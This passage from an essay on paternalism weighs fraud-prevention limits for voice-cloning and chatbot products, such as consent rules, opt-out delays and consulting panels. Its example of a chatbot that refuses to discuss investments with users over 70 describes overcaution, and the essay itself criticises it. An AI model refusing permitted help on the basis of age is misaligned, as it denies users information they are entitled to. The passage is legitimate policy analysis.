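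None of the six conditions holds without exception. The last three apply mainly to limits on the audience and on honest users. A fraudster shouldn't be able to opt out of a ban on fraud, and the ban needn't expire when his victims get better at checking. The third is too strict for dementia, where the problem does lie in the person. A doctor or a court can assess that person individually, which is fairer than presuming incapacity from age. A developer facing a sudden wave of fraud may also have to act first and consult people a month later.

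The fifth condition is the weakest substitute for what it replaces. A panel of 20 pensioners can point out that a warning is condescending or that nobody uses a certain bank, but it can't consent on behalf of several million others. Panels also attract confident people with time to spare, so they may leave out people who have nobody to call.

A fraudster can talk his victim through opting out. He might tell the father to switch off his bank's warnings "so that the payment reaches the police in time". To guard against this, the bank could let anyone opt out but delay the change by a day. The accountant would have to wait only once, and the father would have a day to reach his daughter. A soft paternalist could accept the delay, because it gives people time to learn the facts and then leaves the choice to them.

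Suppose a developer's limit for a new voice model is an increase of 3 percentage points in the success rate of scams. In test calls, the model adds 8 points in a country where banks pay out at once and fraud lines close at five, and 2 points elsewhere. The developer requires users everywhere to prove a speaker's consent before making a copied voice speak that country's language. Fraudsters can't get round this by switching to English, because their victims don't speak it. Telephone companies in the country play a short warning about cloned voices before calls from unknown foreign numbers, and customers can turn it off after a day's delay. A pensioners' association and the banks' ombudsman help to write the warning. In further test calls, the added risk is 2.5 points. The developer publishes the results and promises to drop the consent rule when banks start holding suspicious transfers and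 the added risk stays below 3 points without the rule.

This arrangement meets all six conditions, but it takes up honest users' time. If they make 40,000 requests a month and proof of consent takes three minutes per request, they lose 2,000 hours a month between them. They could reasonably argue that this is unfair, since people who work in other languages don't have to provide proof. But they couldn't say that the developer thinks them too foolish to use the tool, and asking for proof in every language would resolve the fairness complaint.

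Refusing to discuss investments with people over 70 is paternalistic, even if a chatbot's developer could cite older people's large losses to fraud. Those losses partly reflect wealth, and they don't show that an accountant over 70 understands bonds less well than his daughter. The policy restricts possible victims but not fraudsters. It also withholds information that might have exposed a false investment, and it has no opt-out or end date.

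The developer could protect the same people better by having the chatbot respond to signs of fraud in the conversation instead of the user's age. If a user of any age mentions an adviser who guarantees a return and wants the investment kept secret, the chatbot could explain why that is suspicious and suggest ringing the financial regulator on a number that didn't come from the adviser. It would then answer the question about bonds. A user who fears that he will stop understanding such warnings could also name, while he is well, a relative who gets an alert before he moves a large sum. He would have consented to that interference in advance, though he may well be furious when it happens.
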